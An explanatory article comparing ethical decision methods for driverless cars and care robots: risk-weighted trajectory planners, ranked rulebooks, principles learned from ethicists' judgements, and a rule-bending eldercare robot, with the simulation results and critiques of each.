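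The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, lowered it for everyone. The highest risks to the car were similar with both, but the highest risks to other road users, especially vulnerable ones, were clearly lower with the ethical planner. The harm from the simulated accidents mostly followed the same pattern, although total harm to other road users was about the same with both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute such differences between risk and harm to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

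The thesis repeats the comparison with weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off, the average preferences of 247 people in an online survey. Equality then has less than a quarter of the weight of total risk, well below the point where levelling down begins. The thesis also runs each principle alone. These are the accumulated harms, where the figure for other road users includes the vulnerable ones:

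| Planner | Own car | Other road users | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical (three principles) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The selfish planner harmed other people much less than the one that ignores risk, because a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also protects the people it would have hit. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one cut the harm to vulnerable road users by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50, and raised the harm to its own car by 0.51.

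In these simulations, harm to people in other vehicles, calculated by subtracting harm to vulnerable road users from harm to all road users outside the car, rose from 3.16 to 4.23. That increase was twice the car's, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car.

The additional principles may also have contributed little. The planner that minimizes only total risk did slightly better than the combined one for its own car and for other road users as a whole, and almost as well for vulnerable road users. Most of the improvement over the selfish planner therefore seems to come from counting everyone's risk at all. The planner using only the equality principle protected vulnerable road users best but did badly for its own car, and the one using only the worst-off principle caused nearly as much harm as a planner that ignored risk.

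These totals come from few accidents. Each person's harm can be at most 1, so the 3.41 for vulnerable road users could come from as few as four collisions. One serious crash more or less could change the order of the planners in some columns, and the difference between 1.50 and 1.58 means very little.

Other traffic in the simulation followed a fixed course and didn't react to the driverless car, so a vehicle might hit it from behind where a real driver would have braked. Because only the driverless car could act to avoid a collision, Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of the test. Nobody has therefore seen how responsibility, the most contentious of the four principles, affects the planner's driving.

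The fixed traffic also complicates the results for the risk limit. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) reported from 2,000 scenarios that lower limits can reduce risk. In the thesis, a limit of one in 100,000 lowered the ethical planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a limit of one in a million lowered it only to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this to the car slowing down or stopping to avoid risk, which can cause accidents when other road users don't react.

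### Do the principles belong together?

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, published in the same journal, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticized how the planner uses ethics. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they object that the planner takes some principles out of their context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain situations.

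The maximin principle illustrates the problem with context. Rawls used it to choose the basic institutions of a society. He imagined people making this choice without knowing what position they would have, and without any basis for estimating their chances. Caution about the worst outcome makes sense in that situation. The Munich planner, however, calculates a probability for every collision and omits it only from the maximin term, so Rawls's reason for ignoring probabilities doesn't apply.

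The principles conflict in the cyclist example, where total risk favours trajectory A and equality favours B. In the 2,000 scenarios, the total-risk, equality and worst-off principles mostly led to similar trajectories, but in some scenarios two principles favoured positions for the car two seconds later that were more than 15 metres apart. The planner uses a weighted sum to settle such conflicts, so their existence alone doesn't count against it. But the trajectory it chooses is only as well justified as the weights.

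Geisslinger and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. Geisslinger's thesis, submitted a few months after the objection appeared, doesn't name the critics but defends combining the principles. Used alone, each principle leads to choices that most people would reject, as the example of the 50% chance and the certain injuries shows for maximin. A European Commission expert group also recommended combining principles. Geisslinger adds that engineers try to improve on existing systems, whereas ethical theories are meant to provide complete and consistent solutions, and calls the planner a first suggestion.

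This is a reasonable defence of using more than one principle. It doesn't explain why a principle designed for the institutions of a society should govern how a car drives, and the poor results for maximin on its own make that question more pressing. The thesis reports that for 80.6% of the survey's participants, some combination of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers. People's judgements therefore fit a weighted sum of the principles fairly well, although that doesn't show the judgements are right.

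Geisslinger and colleagues say that the weights should come from a social consensus among all road users. According to the thesis, a survey average is only a compromise. Kirchmair and Paulo have since written a book on how to regulate such dilemmas. In *Enter Technico*, a review of the book, Hölzer (2025) reports their view that the public has to make these decisions whether it likes it or not.

### Risk as other road users see it

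Tolksdorf and colleagues instead criticise the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose a driverless car overtakes a slower vehicle through its driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead. The manoeuvre looks safe to the driverless car because it has tracked the other vehicle the whole time and can predict its path well, but the other driver has only just noticed the car and can't tell what it will do next.

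They argue that the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each road user and in how well road users can predict each other. They seem to be mistaken about the first, because the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist and a car very different values for the same collision. The second criticism holds, because the planner bases its collision probabilities on the car's predictions of others and does not estimate how well they can predict the car.

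Their own planner calculates a separate risk cost for each side. An egoistic setting minimizes the car's own cost, *J*<sub>e</sub>, an altruistic setting minimizes the cost from the other road users' perspectives, *J*<sub>a</sub>, and a collective setting minimizes the average of the two:

$$J_c = \frac{J_e + J_a}{2}$$

Tolksdorf and colleagues ran it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where vehicles merge and 65 recorded on an American highway. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, because hardly any good models exist yet of what other drivers expect from a driverless car.

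In one merging scenario with the collective setting, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other road users could predict its movements well. When they were less certain, it braked and merged behind the second vehicle, where there was more room. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars waited for it to pass.

Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered every other road user's by 8.4% to 22.3%. Because these percentages have different bases, they don't show whether the others gained more than the car lost. But the combined risk cost was equal or lower with the collective setting at every level of uncertainty. The collective setting hardly slowed the car, which covered about 52 metres on average at the T-junctions with either setting.

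The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk than the collective setting did, without making other road users consistently much safer. A planner that gives no weight to its own passengers will accept a large risk to them for a tiny reduction in someone else's risk. In the cyclist example, it would choose B over A even if B raised the passenger's risk to 0.9.

A planner designed to minimize the combined risk cost should do well on that measure. The failure of the altruistic setting and the small loss to the car are more informative, because the design didn't guarantee either. The thesis reports harm from simulated accidents, whereas Tolksdorf and colleagues report only estimated risk. They also treat all other road users as one group, so their results don't show whether cyclists and pedestrians benefit as much as people in cars. As in the Munich test, the other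 traffic didn't react to the car.

They also found that the Munich team's prediction network, which they used themselves, often predicted physically impossible movements and was too confident about the first moments of a prediction. When a prediction exceeded a limit on acceleration, they replaced it with a simpler calculation. These flaws matter for the Munich results too, because every risk value in them starts from one of that network's predictions. The thesis also notes that the planner doesn't allow for errors in detecting other road users or in locating the car, and that some of the predicted positions lie off the road, which makes collisions seem less likely than they are.

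### Has anyone driven it?

When the paper came out, TUM (2023) announced that the team had tested the planner only in simulation and intended to try it on the road with EDGAR, the university's research vehicle, a Volkswagen van with added sensors and computers. The thesis still described the road tests as planned.

EDGAR has driven in real traffic. TUM arranged a two-day trial in the crowded streets around Munich's Oktoberfest, and All About Industries' *Autonomous driving testing methodology trialed under real traffic conditions* reports a drive in Berlin, whose results the organizers presented in June 2026. The Berlin drive took place under Level 4 conditions, meaning the car drives itself within a defined area without relying on a person to take over. It was meant to try out the official approval procedure on a fictitious application, according to the project description by the TÜV-Verband,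 the association of Germany's technical inspection companies. Neither drive tested the risk formulas, and no road test of the ethical planner appears to have been published.

Speed is one obstacle. The planner is supposed to deliver a new trajectory every 0.1 seconds, but the prototype in the thesis needs about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory, or 0.27 seconds for 100 candidates, plus another 0.1 seconds to predict the other traffic. Almost all the extra time goes into estimating the risks rather than weighing them against each other. This problem looks solvable, because the prototype ran on a single core of a laptop processor and could evaluate many trajectories at once on better hardware.

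A drive through a city could show whether the planner is fast enough and how people respond to it. It could also provide the first evidence on the responsibility term, since real road users react. But it would be unlikely to show whether the planner shares risk fairly. Geisslinger found that the ethical and selfish planners choose almost the same trajectory in most scenes and that the difference appears only in the totals over many scenarios, so a passenger in EDGAR would probably not notice which planner was driving.

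## Rulebooks: ranking driving rules instead of weighting them

In the Munich planner's weighted sum, a large enough saving in travel time can outweigh a little more risk. A rulebook replaces the weights with a ranking. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues described the method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) and used it on the driverless cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

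Each rule gives every possible course of events a score, which is 0 if the car keeps the rule and higher the worse the car breaks it. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. If every breach scored 1, a car that had to speed up briefly could not improve its score by slowing down again. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes. They use no hard constraints, because a moving car must do something even when every option is terrible.

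The designers then rank the rules. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if, wherever *x* breaks a rule *r* more badly, it does better on some rule *r′* that ranks higher:

$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is a rule } r' \text{ ranked above } r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

Designers don't have to rank every rule against every other. Suppose a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, and the designers rank getting past it highest and keeping the path short lowest. They place two rules in between, staying in the lane and keeping a safe distance from the vehicle, without ranking either above the other.

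| Trajectory | Blocked | Leaves lane | Too close | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0 | 1 | short |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | long |
| Cross the line widely | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

All three ways of passing rank above staying behind, and crossing the line ranks above crossing it widely because the path is shorter. The rulebook doesn't rank squeezing past against crossing the line. Censi and colleagues leave such gaps on purpose, so that whoever builds the car can settle details that the rulebook's writers don't care about. When they ranked lane keeping above distance, nuTonomy's planner squeezed past, and with the opposite ranking it crossed the line.

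### Whose fault is the collision?

Suppose an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop. If the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing a double line, the car crosses the line when the next lane is empty. If a vehicle is coming the other way in that lane, the car will collide with something whether it swerves or stays. To handle this case, Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two and rank the rule against collisions that are the car's fault above the rule against collisions that others cause. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle, because it would be to blame for a crash on the wrong side of the road.

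They tried this with the planner of a Renault Zoe research car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. The planner registered two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching slowly. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the vehicle there at a lower speed. With fault ranked first, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic.

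The ranking by fault therefore led to the faster impact. This ranking can be defended morally, since the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong, but it also suits a company that wants to avoid paying damages. It applies however unequal the harms are, so the car would stay in its lane even if that killed someone and swerving only dented a bumper. The Munich planner instead gives less weight to risks faced by whoever is responsible for the danger, so a much greater harm can still outweigh fault.

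### Adding local rules below shared ones

Censi and colleagues propose an international rulebook that each country and company can refine, for instance by adding a rule about which side of the road to drive on. They allow three changes: ranking two rules that had no order between them, merging rules of equal rank into one score, and adding a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these changes can reverse a preference in the original rulebook. A new rule at the bottom, for example, can only decide between trajectories that the existing rules leave undecided.

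New rules can be added only at the bottom of a finished rulebook, because a rule inserted higher up may overturn existing preferences. This protects the safety rules at the top, but it gives people who add rules later less say. For example, a country that cares a great deal about farm animals can't add a rule about them above lane keeping once the shared rulebook is finished. A shared rulebook should therefore be short and leave many pairs of rules unranked.

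In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, too many to consider one by one, so the researchers proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups. They think only human safety has a fixed place, at the top, and that regulators, not engineers, should set the other important priorities after a public debate.

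### Two trajectories that break the same rules

Often every available trajectory breaks at least one rule, and the comparison then depends on how badly each trajectory breaks the rules. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter version of the rulebook in which any two rules either have equal rank or one ranks above the other. In the paper's example, keeping clear of parked vehicles ranks highest, lane keeping and the speed limit share the next rank, and comfort comes last.

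Trajectory A passes too close to a parked vehicle, so it loses to B and C, which don't. B and C both break second-rank rules, but B's worst violation at that rank is 0.1 and C's is 0.4, so B wins. Comfort would count only if B and C were tied. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) gives an earlier version of the example with scores of 0.35 and 0.4, and the lower score still wins despite the much smaller gap.

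Because only the worst violation counts, a trajectory that scored 0.3 on both lane keeping and speed would beat one that scored 0.4 on speed alone, even though its violations add up to 0.6. The comparison also requires a common scale for lane and speed violations. Xiao and colleagues scale every score to between 0 and 1, and if they halved all the lane scores, some comparisons would change, just as if they had changed a weight. Rules of equal rank therefore bring back part of the problem that a ranking is supposed to avoid.

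### What a sum gets wrong

In a weighted sum, many small gains can outweigh a grave harm, just as two lesser concerns together outweighed a greater one in the gas leak example.

If a second of delay costs 1 point, a charge of a million points prevents this for a collision with a score of 1. But scores vary continuously, and a light contact that scores 0.0001 would still cost only 100 points, the same as 100 seconds of waiting. With two rules, a sum follows the ranking only if the lower rule's weight *w* satisfies

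$$w < \frac{d}{D}$$

where *d* is the difference between two trajectories on the higher rule and *D* is the lower rule's difference in the other direction. As *d* can be as small as one likes, no fixed weight works for every pair.

*Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by changing the weights during the search. The planner starts with a weighted sum in which every rule has some influence, then gradually shrinks the weights of the lower rules relative to the higher ones. For any two trajectories, the sum eventually puts them in the same order as the ranking.

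The usual alternative is to optimize one rule at a time, starting at the top. Such a planner can settle on a trajectory that looks good for the top rule before it considers the lower rules, which might have led it to a better one. Penlington and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations based on traffic recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo. The methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios. The researchers then tested 15 variants of a scene in which a vehicle cuts in and brakes behind a traffic jam. Arriving on time ranked above lane keeping, so the ranking favoured moving to the free lane. The rule-by-rule planner stayed behind the vehicle in all 15 variants. Lexicographic Descent changed lanes in 14 and had the better result in 13.

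The two failures worsened Lexicographic Descent's average score on the top-ranked collision rule, which also covers keeping a safe distance. Over the 15 variants, it averaged 0.0038, worse than the rule-by-rule planner's 0.00006. The method also doesn't guarantee the best trajectory. In a small mathematical test, it found the best solution from only 2.5% of starting points when the weights shrank quickly, and from all of them when the weights shrank slowly.

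### What a strict ranking gets wrong

Penlington and colleagues treated scores that differed by less than 0.001 as ties, which keeps a trivial difference on a high-ranked rule from overriding all the rules below it.

However, ignoring small differences can make a planner's preferences circular. Suppose the planner ignores differences in risk below one in a million and, when the difference is that small, chooses the faster trajectory.

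| Trajectory | Risk (per million) | Time | Risk above a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 30 s | 0 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 20 s | 0 |
| Fast | 1.6 | 10 s | 0.6 |

The medium-speed trajectory ranks above the slow one, and the fast one ranks above the medium, because each saves time and the risks are close. But the slow trajectory ranks above the fast one, because their risks differ by more than one in a million. The planner therefore has no best option, since each trajectory ranks below one of the others.

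Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, avoids such circles by giving each rule a fixed threshold *γ* and counting only the risk above it:

$$r_{\text{risk}} = \max(\rho - \gamma,\, 0)$$

Here *ρ* is the risk of breaking the rule, which the designers can measure by the average outcome, the worst case or the average of the worst few per cent. With a threshold of one in a million, slow and medium tie on risk, and medium wins because it takes less time. Wongpiromsarn's method also accounts for how the car's behaviour affects other people. For example, a pedestrian is more likely to step onto a crossing if the car slows down.

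The threshold makes trivial differences in risk decisive less often, but they can still decide the choice. A trajectory with a risk of 1.01 in a million still loses to one with a risk of 0.99 in a million, however much time it saves. Someone also has to choose the threshold, which is as much an ethical judgement as choosing a weight.

### Values that a robot keeps or breaks

Grandi and colleagues' hospital robot had to choose between asking people to move and sounding a horn. Their framework ranks values that a plan either keeps or breaks. It would also suit a household robot, and one of their sample values is to close outside doors immediately after opening them in cold weather. They rank the values because counting how many each plan keeps can give absurd results. If a robot can avoid killing someone or avoid leaving a door open, but not both, the two plans tie.

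Several values can share a rank, and Grandi and colleagues offer two ways to compare plans within a rank. In the cautious version, a plan is better only if it keeps every value that the other keeps and at least one more. If each plan keeps a value that the other breaks, neither is better, as with the unranked pairs in a rulebook. In the other version, the plan that keeps more values is better, and if the plans tie, they are compared at the next rank.

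With values of this kind, a tiny difference in degree can't affect the choice, but a small breach counts as much as a large one. Leaving a door open for a minute is as bad as leaving it open all night, unless the designers write separate values for the two cases.

### The Reasonable Crowd

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), a study at the driverless-car company Motional, tested whether people's own judgements fit a ranking. The researchers created 92 traffic scenarios and simulated several ways of driving through each, for a total of 576 drives. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, 65 people watched pairs of videos and picked the more reasonable driving. Participants needed to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and to pass a test with easy pairs. They gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

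Experts had written a 14-rule rulebook without seeing these answers. It ranked avoiding collisions with vulnerable road users first and avoiding collisions with vehicles second. It ranked neither option higher in 118 pairs, and in the others its ranking matched the crowd's 78.9% of the time. The median annotator agreed with the crowd's overall verdict 84.1% of the time.

Helou and colleagues also trained several models on the crowd's answers, using the same 14 violation scores. One, logistic regression, uses a weighted sum, so the study compares ranking and weighting directly. For the pairs the rulebook did not decide, they added a small decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest combines many such trees and is much harder to interpret.

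| Model | All pairs | At most 60% of annotators agreed | Over 90% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook plus decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Weighted sum | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

Overall, the rulebook and the weighted sum did about equally well, with a gap of 0.7 points that is well within the margin of error. This is a good result for the rulebook, because the sum's weights were learned from the crowd's answers, which the experts had never seen. But the rulebook still gave the opposite answer in about one in eight of the cases where more than nine in ten annotators agreed.

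One of these cases shows the weakness of a strict ranking. In one drive, the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. In the other, it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators who saw the pair preferred the second drive, but the rulebook rated the first one better because straying broke a higher-ranked rule. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of a higher-ranked rule when it is smaller than a threshold learned from data.

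The weighted sum made a worse mistake on a pair where the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. It rated hitting the pedestrian as better, and so did the random forest, although about 14% of the pairs contained a collision they could learn from. The rulebook rated hitting the vehicle as better, which 29 of 34 annotators also preferred. An accuracy score counts this error the same as a misjudged lane change, so methods with similar scores can differ greatly in safety. This is a strong argument for using a ranking for the gravest harms.

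The scenarios were simple, with sunny weather and no cyclists, traffic lights or stop signs. The videos also didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something, so the study is better evidence about everyday road manners than about collisions.

### Rulebooks in driving software

The clearest claim that a rulebook has controlled real cars is still the one nuTonomy made in 2019. Recent work is closer to research than to a product. *ScenicRules* (2026) is a set of test scenarios for driving software in which designers can reorder whole groups of rules, such as those for passenger comfort or for making the car's intentions clear, to suit the driving context. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a rulebook with a planner that learns to look further ahead. Without that foresight, a car overtaking a long truck may keep every rule until it reaches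 a no-overtaking sign, too late to get back into its lane. By then every trajectory still open to the car breaks a rule, so no ranking can prevent a violation.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, that is fast enough for a moving vehicle. The planner's nine families of rules fall into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. It computes a new trajectory ten times a second, typically in 28 milliseconds. Solving the tiers one after another would take too long, so the planner combines them in a single sum with weights that differ by orders of magnitude.

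Hajieghrary and colleagues state that this favours the higher tiers without guaranteeing their priority. The sum squares each violation, so small ones add very little to it. If safety had a weight of 10,000 and comfort a weight of 1, a safety violation of 0.01 would add only as much as a comfort violation of 1. Within a tier, only the worst violation at each moment counts, as in the comparison by Xiao and colleagues. The planner also records how far it breaks each rule in every cycle, so an engineer can review the violations later.

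In 150 simulated scenarios, the planner followed 16 safety and traffic rules almost exactly as well as the recorded human drivers, with an average difference of 0.04 percentage points. But its compliance was 2.3 points lower than theirs for the speed limit and 2.9 points lower for staying off surfaces that vehicles can't drive on, mainly in the scenarios where its path differed most from the human's. Torc describes the planner as research, not as part of any production vehicle.

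## Elderly-care robots: duties learned from ethicists, and rules a robot may bend

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had a program work out a robot's ethical priorities, whereas the designers of a rulebook rank its rules themselves. Ethicists judge particular cases, such as whether a robot should report that a patient has refused a medicine, and the program looks for a general principle that fits their judgements.

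One of the Andersons' first programs advised nurses on whether to try again when a patient refused treatment. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) notes that nobody tested it with users. By 2010 the Andersons had moved on to a robot, and in Scientific American they described how it used an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take a medicine. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) presents a later version, in simulation and on a physical robot.

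Their approach builds on the philosopher W. D. Ross's 1930 theory of prima facie duties. A prima facie duty, such as avoiding harm or keeping a promise, holds unless a more pressing duty overrides it. When two duties conflict, Ross relied on the moral judgement of thoughtful, well-educated people.

### Six actions and seven duties

The robot can charge its battery, remind a patient to take medicine, engage with the patient, warn a patient who refuses, notify an overseer or look for a task. It keeps track of conditions such as a low battery, a refused medicine or an ignored warning, and uses them to score each action on seven duties. A positive score means that the action satisfies the duty, and a negative score means that it violates it. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give these scores for one moment in the robot's day:

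| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The other three duties (preventing harm, preventing immobility and avoiding long spells without interaction) score 0 for every action here. The robot chooses to remind the patient. Adding up the scores would not have been enough to make this choice, because charging, reminding and seeking a task all total −1. The robot needs a principle that ranks keeping a commitment above staying charged.

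### Learning from a refused medicine

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe the program that learns such principles. It compares two actions by subtracting their scores, duty by duty. A principle is a list of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for some of these differences. One action counts as at least as good as another if it meets every minimum in at least one clause:

$$p(a_1, a_2) = \bigvee_{j} \bigwedge_{i} \left(\Delta d_i \ge v_{i,j}\right)$$

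Here Δ*d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between the two actions on duty *i*, and *v*<sub>i,j</sub> is the minimum that clause *j* sets for it.

*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, by Hooker and Kim, describes one of the Andersons' examples, in which a patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable, and missing it does no harm. Notifying a supervisor scores (0, 1, −2) on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order, and not notifying scores (0, −1, 2). The Andersons follow two biomedical ethicists in judging that not notifying is right.

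Subtracting the scores for notifying from those for not notifying gives (0, −2, 4). The principle has to accept this comparison and reject its reverse, (0, 2, −4). GenEth starts with minimums so low that everything passes, and raises them until the reverse fails. Only the minimum for autonomy can separate the two, and raising it to −3 is enough. After this one case, the principle rejects an action only if it is at least four points worse on autonomy.

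Now add an invented second case, in which missing the medicine would do real harm and the ethicists want the robot to notify. If notifying scores (1, 1, −2) and not notifying (−1, −1, 2), the difference in favour of notifying is (2, 2, −4). The first principle gets this wrong, so the program has to tighten it and add a clause:

$$\Delta\text{harm} \ge 1 \quad\text{or}\quad \left(\Delta\text{harm} \ge -1 \ \text{and}\ \Delta\text{autonomy} \ge -3\right)$$

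"Harm" here stands for the duty to avoid harm, so a higher score is better. Notifying is now the better choice whenever it scores at least two points higher on avoiding harm, however low it scores on autonomy. This is a broad rule to draw from two cases. Anderson and Anderson want a principle to be no more specific than its cases require, and they treat what it implies for new cases as provisional.

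With so few cases, the sorting can also go wrong, much as it did in the driving planner that ignored small differences in risk. If three actions score 0, 1 and 2 on avoiding harm and are otherwise equal, the principle ties each with its neighbour but ranks the third above the first. A sorting method that compares only neighbours could therefore leave the worst action at the top. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive ordering, which would prevent this, but minimum differences alone don't guarantee one. Adding a case in which the only difference is one point of harm would make the program tighten the minimums, removing this particular fault.

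They prefer clauses to weights partly because they proved in 2006 that a weighted sum can't capture how the duties interact. Clauses also make the robot's choice easy to explain, since an engineer can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it.

### The agreement test

Anderson and Anderson tested four principles that a program had learned by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice dilemmas. The program had already learned from 17 of the dilemmas: four about medicine reminders, four about whether to question a patient's refusal of treatment, three about search and rescue, and six about when a car should take over from its driver. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140 (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every dilemma.

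The figure somewhat overstates the program's success because one of the five ethicists was the project's own, and he or she agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, and the most sceptical of them in 75%. Agreement on the 17 training cases shows that other ethicists share the judgements that went into the program. Only the remaining 11 dilemmas tested whether the principles carry over to new situations. Disagreement was greatest over the refusal of treatment, which Anderson and Anderson consider too sensitive for a machine anyway.

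The test also took the descriptions of the dilemmas as given. A robot in someone's home has to work out from a camera and a microphone whether a patient has refused a medicine or not heard the reminder. If its scores for the situation are wrong, it may choose the wrong action even with a good principle.

### Do ethicists know best?

Anderson and Anderson argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. They also think a machine should not decide questions on which ethicists really disagree.

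At a 2018 conference, Hooker and Kim answered that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding. For example, if a patient refuses insulin and the robot does nothing, the refusal goes unreported. They also doubt that ethicists' intuitions deserve this authority, since irrelevant details can sway people's moral intuitions and they see no evidence that professionals do better. Their support for the last point is thin because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite is about whether ethicists live by their beliefs and does not directly test their intuitions.

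In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues respond differently to the lack of agreement, by giving a robot cases drawn from several ethical theories.

Hooker and Kim's second objection is that it makes no sense for the value of one person's autonomy to depend on how many others would profit from violating it. They imagine a company that has an innocent manager sent to prison to raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the wrong to the manager must count for at least 10,001 points to outweigh their gains. With a single shareholder, 2 points would be enough.

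GenEth doesn't add duties up, so this argument against summing them doesn't apply to it. Under the two-clause principle above, an action that is four points worse on autonomy and no better on avoiding harm loses to the alternative, however much good it does. However, the method would allow ethicists to supply cases that teach the program to let a large benefit override autonomy.

The more serious criticism is that the −2 for notifying may be a mistake to begin with. On Hooker and Kim's account, an action violates someone's autonomy only if it interferes with what that person plans to do. A patient may not want the supervisor to know, but that is a preference and not a plan. If notifying led to a loss of privileges the patient meant to use, it would interfere, unless the patient had given informed consent to that arrangement on moving in. They therefore propose this rule:

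$$\text{consented} \wedge \neg\,\text{took medicine} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{notify}$$

A patient who has agreed to the rule can still plan to use the privileges after taking the medicine. The robot reports only if the patient hasn't taken it, so the rule can't conflict with this plan. Consent counts only if the patient understands the consequences and has a realistic alternative.

The Andersons seem not to have answered Hooker and Kim directly. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* repeats the argument from consensus. But agreement among ethicists about whether to notify would not show that autonomy was the reason, and a program that learns from the wrong reason may choose the wrong action in the next case.

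### A robot that may break a rule

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) give the robot fixed rules but let it break them. They call this pro-social rule bending, after research on people who break a rule at work for someone else's benefit. The robot's exceptions come from past cases, whereas some other researchers have written exceptions in advance with lawyers and philosophers.

At every step, the robot checks each possible action against its rules and estimates how the action would affect values such as the resident's autonomy and wellbeing. It also looks up the most similar cases in a collection that includes expert opinions on each one. If those opinions contradict a rule, the robot may break the rule when the expected benefit is high enough and the risk low enough. Whoever sets up the robot adjusts these thresholds through its "character", which includes how strongly it prefers each value. The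 stronger the preference for a value, the less that value has to benefit to justify an exception.

Ramanayake and Nallur, in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, simulated a robot that follows a resident around the home and records daily activities to help detect cognitive problems. The resident goes into the bathroom and tells the robot not to follow. These visits last ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five. The robot can stay outside, go in or go to its charger. On a scale from 1 to 10, the robot's character had a preference of 9 for wellbeing and 3 each for autonomy and for staying available. An experienced care practitioner had checked the robot's store of cases.

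They compared it with a robot that always obeys its rules and with one that adds up the scores for the three values. Each step in the simulation lasts 30 seconds, and the count includes the resident's walk to the bathroom.

| Situation | Always obeys | Adds up scores | May break rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident out after 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Resident out after 20 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
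| Resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| Past emergencies in the bathroom | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

If the resident has collapsed, the obedient robot waits outside forever. The rule-bending robot goes in after about 20 minutes of simulated time, and the adding robot goes in after more than two hours. In a fifth case, the robot's battery is nearly empty. The adding robot leaves for the charger at once, while the rule-bending robot stays nearby as long as it can and comes back to check after charging.

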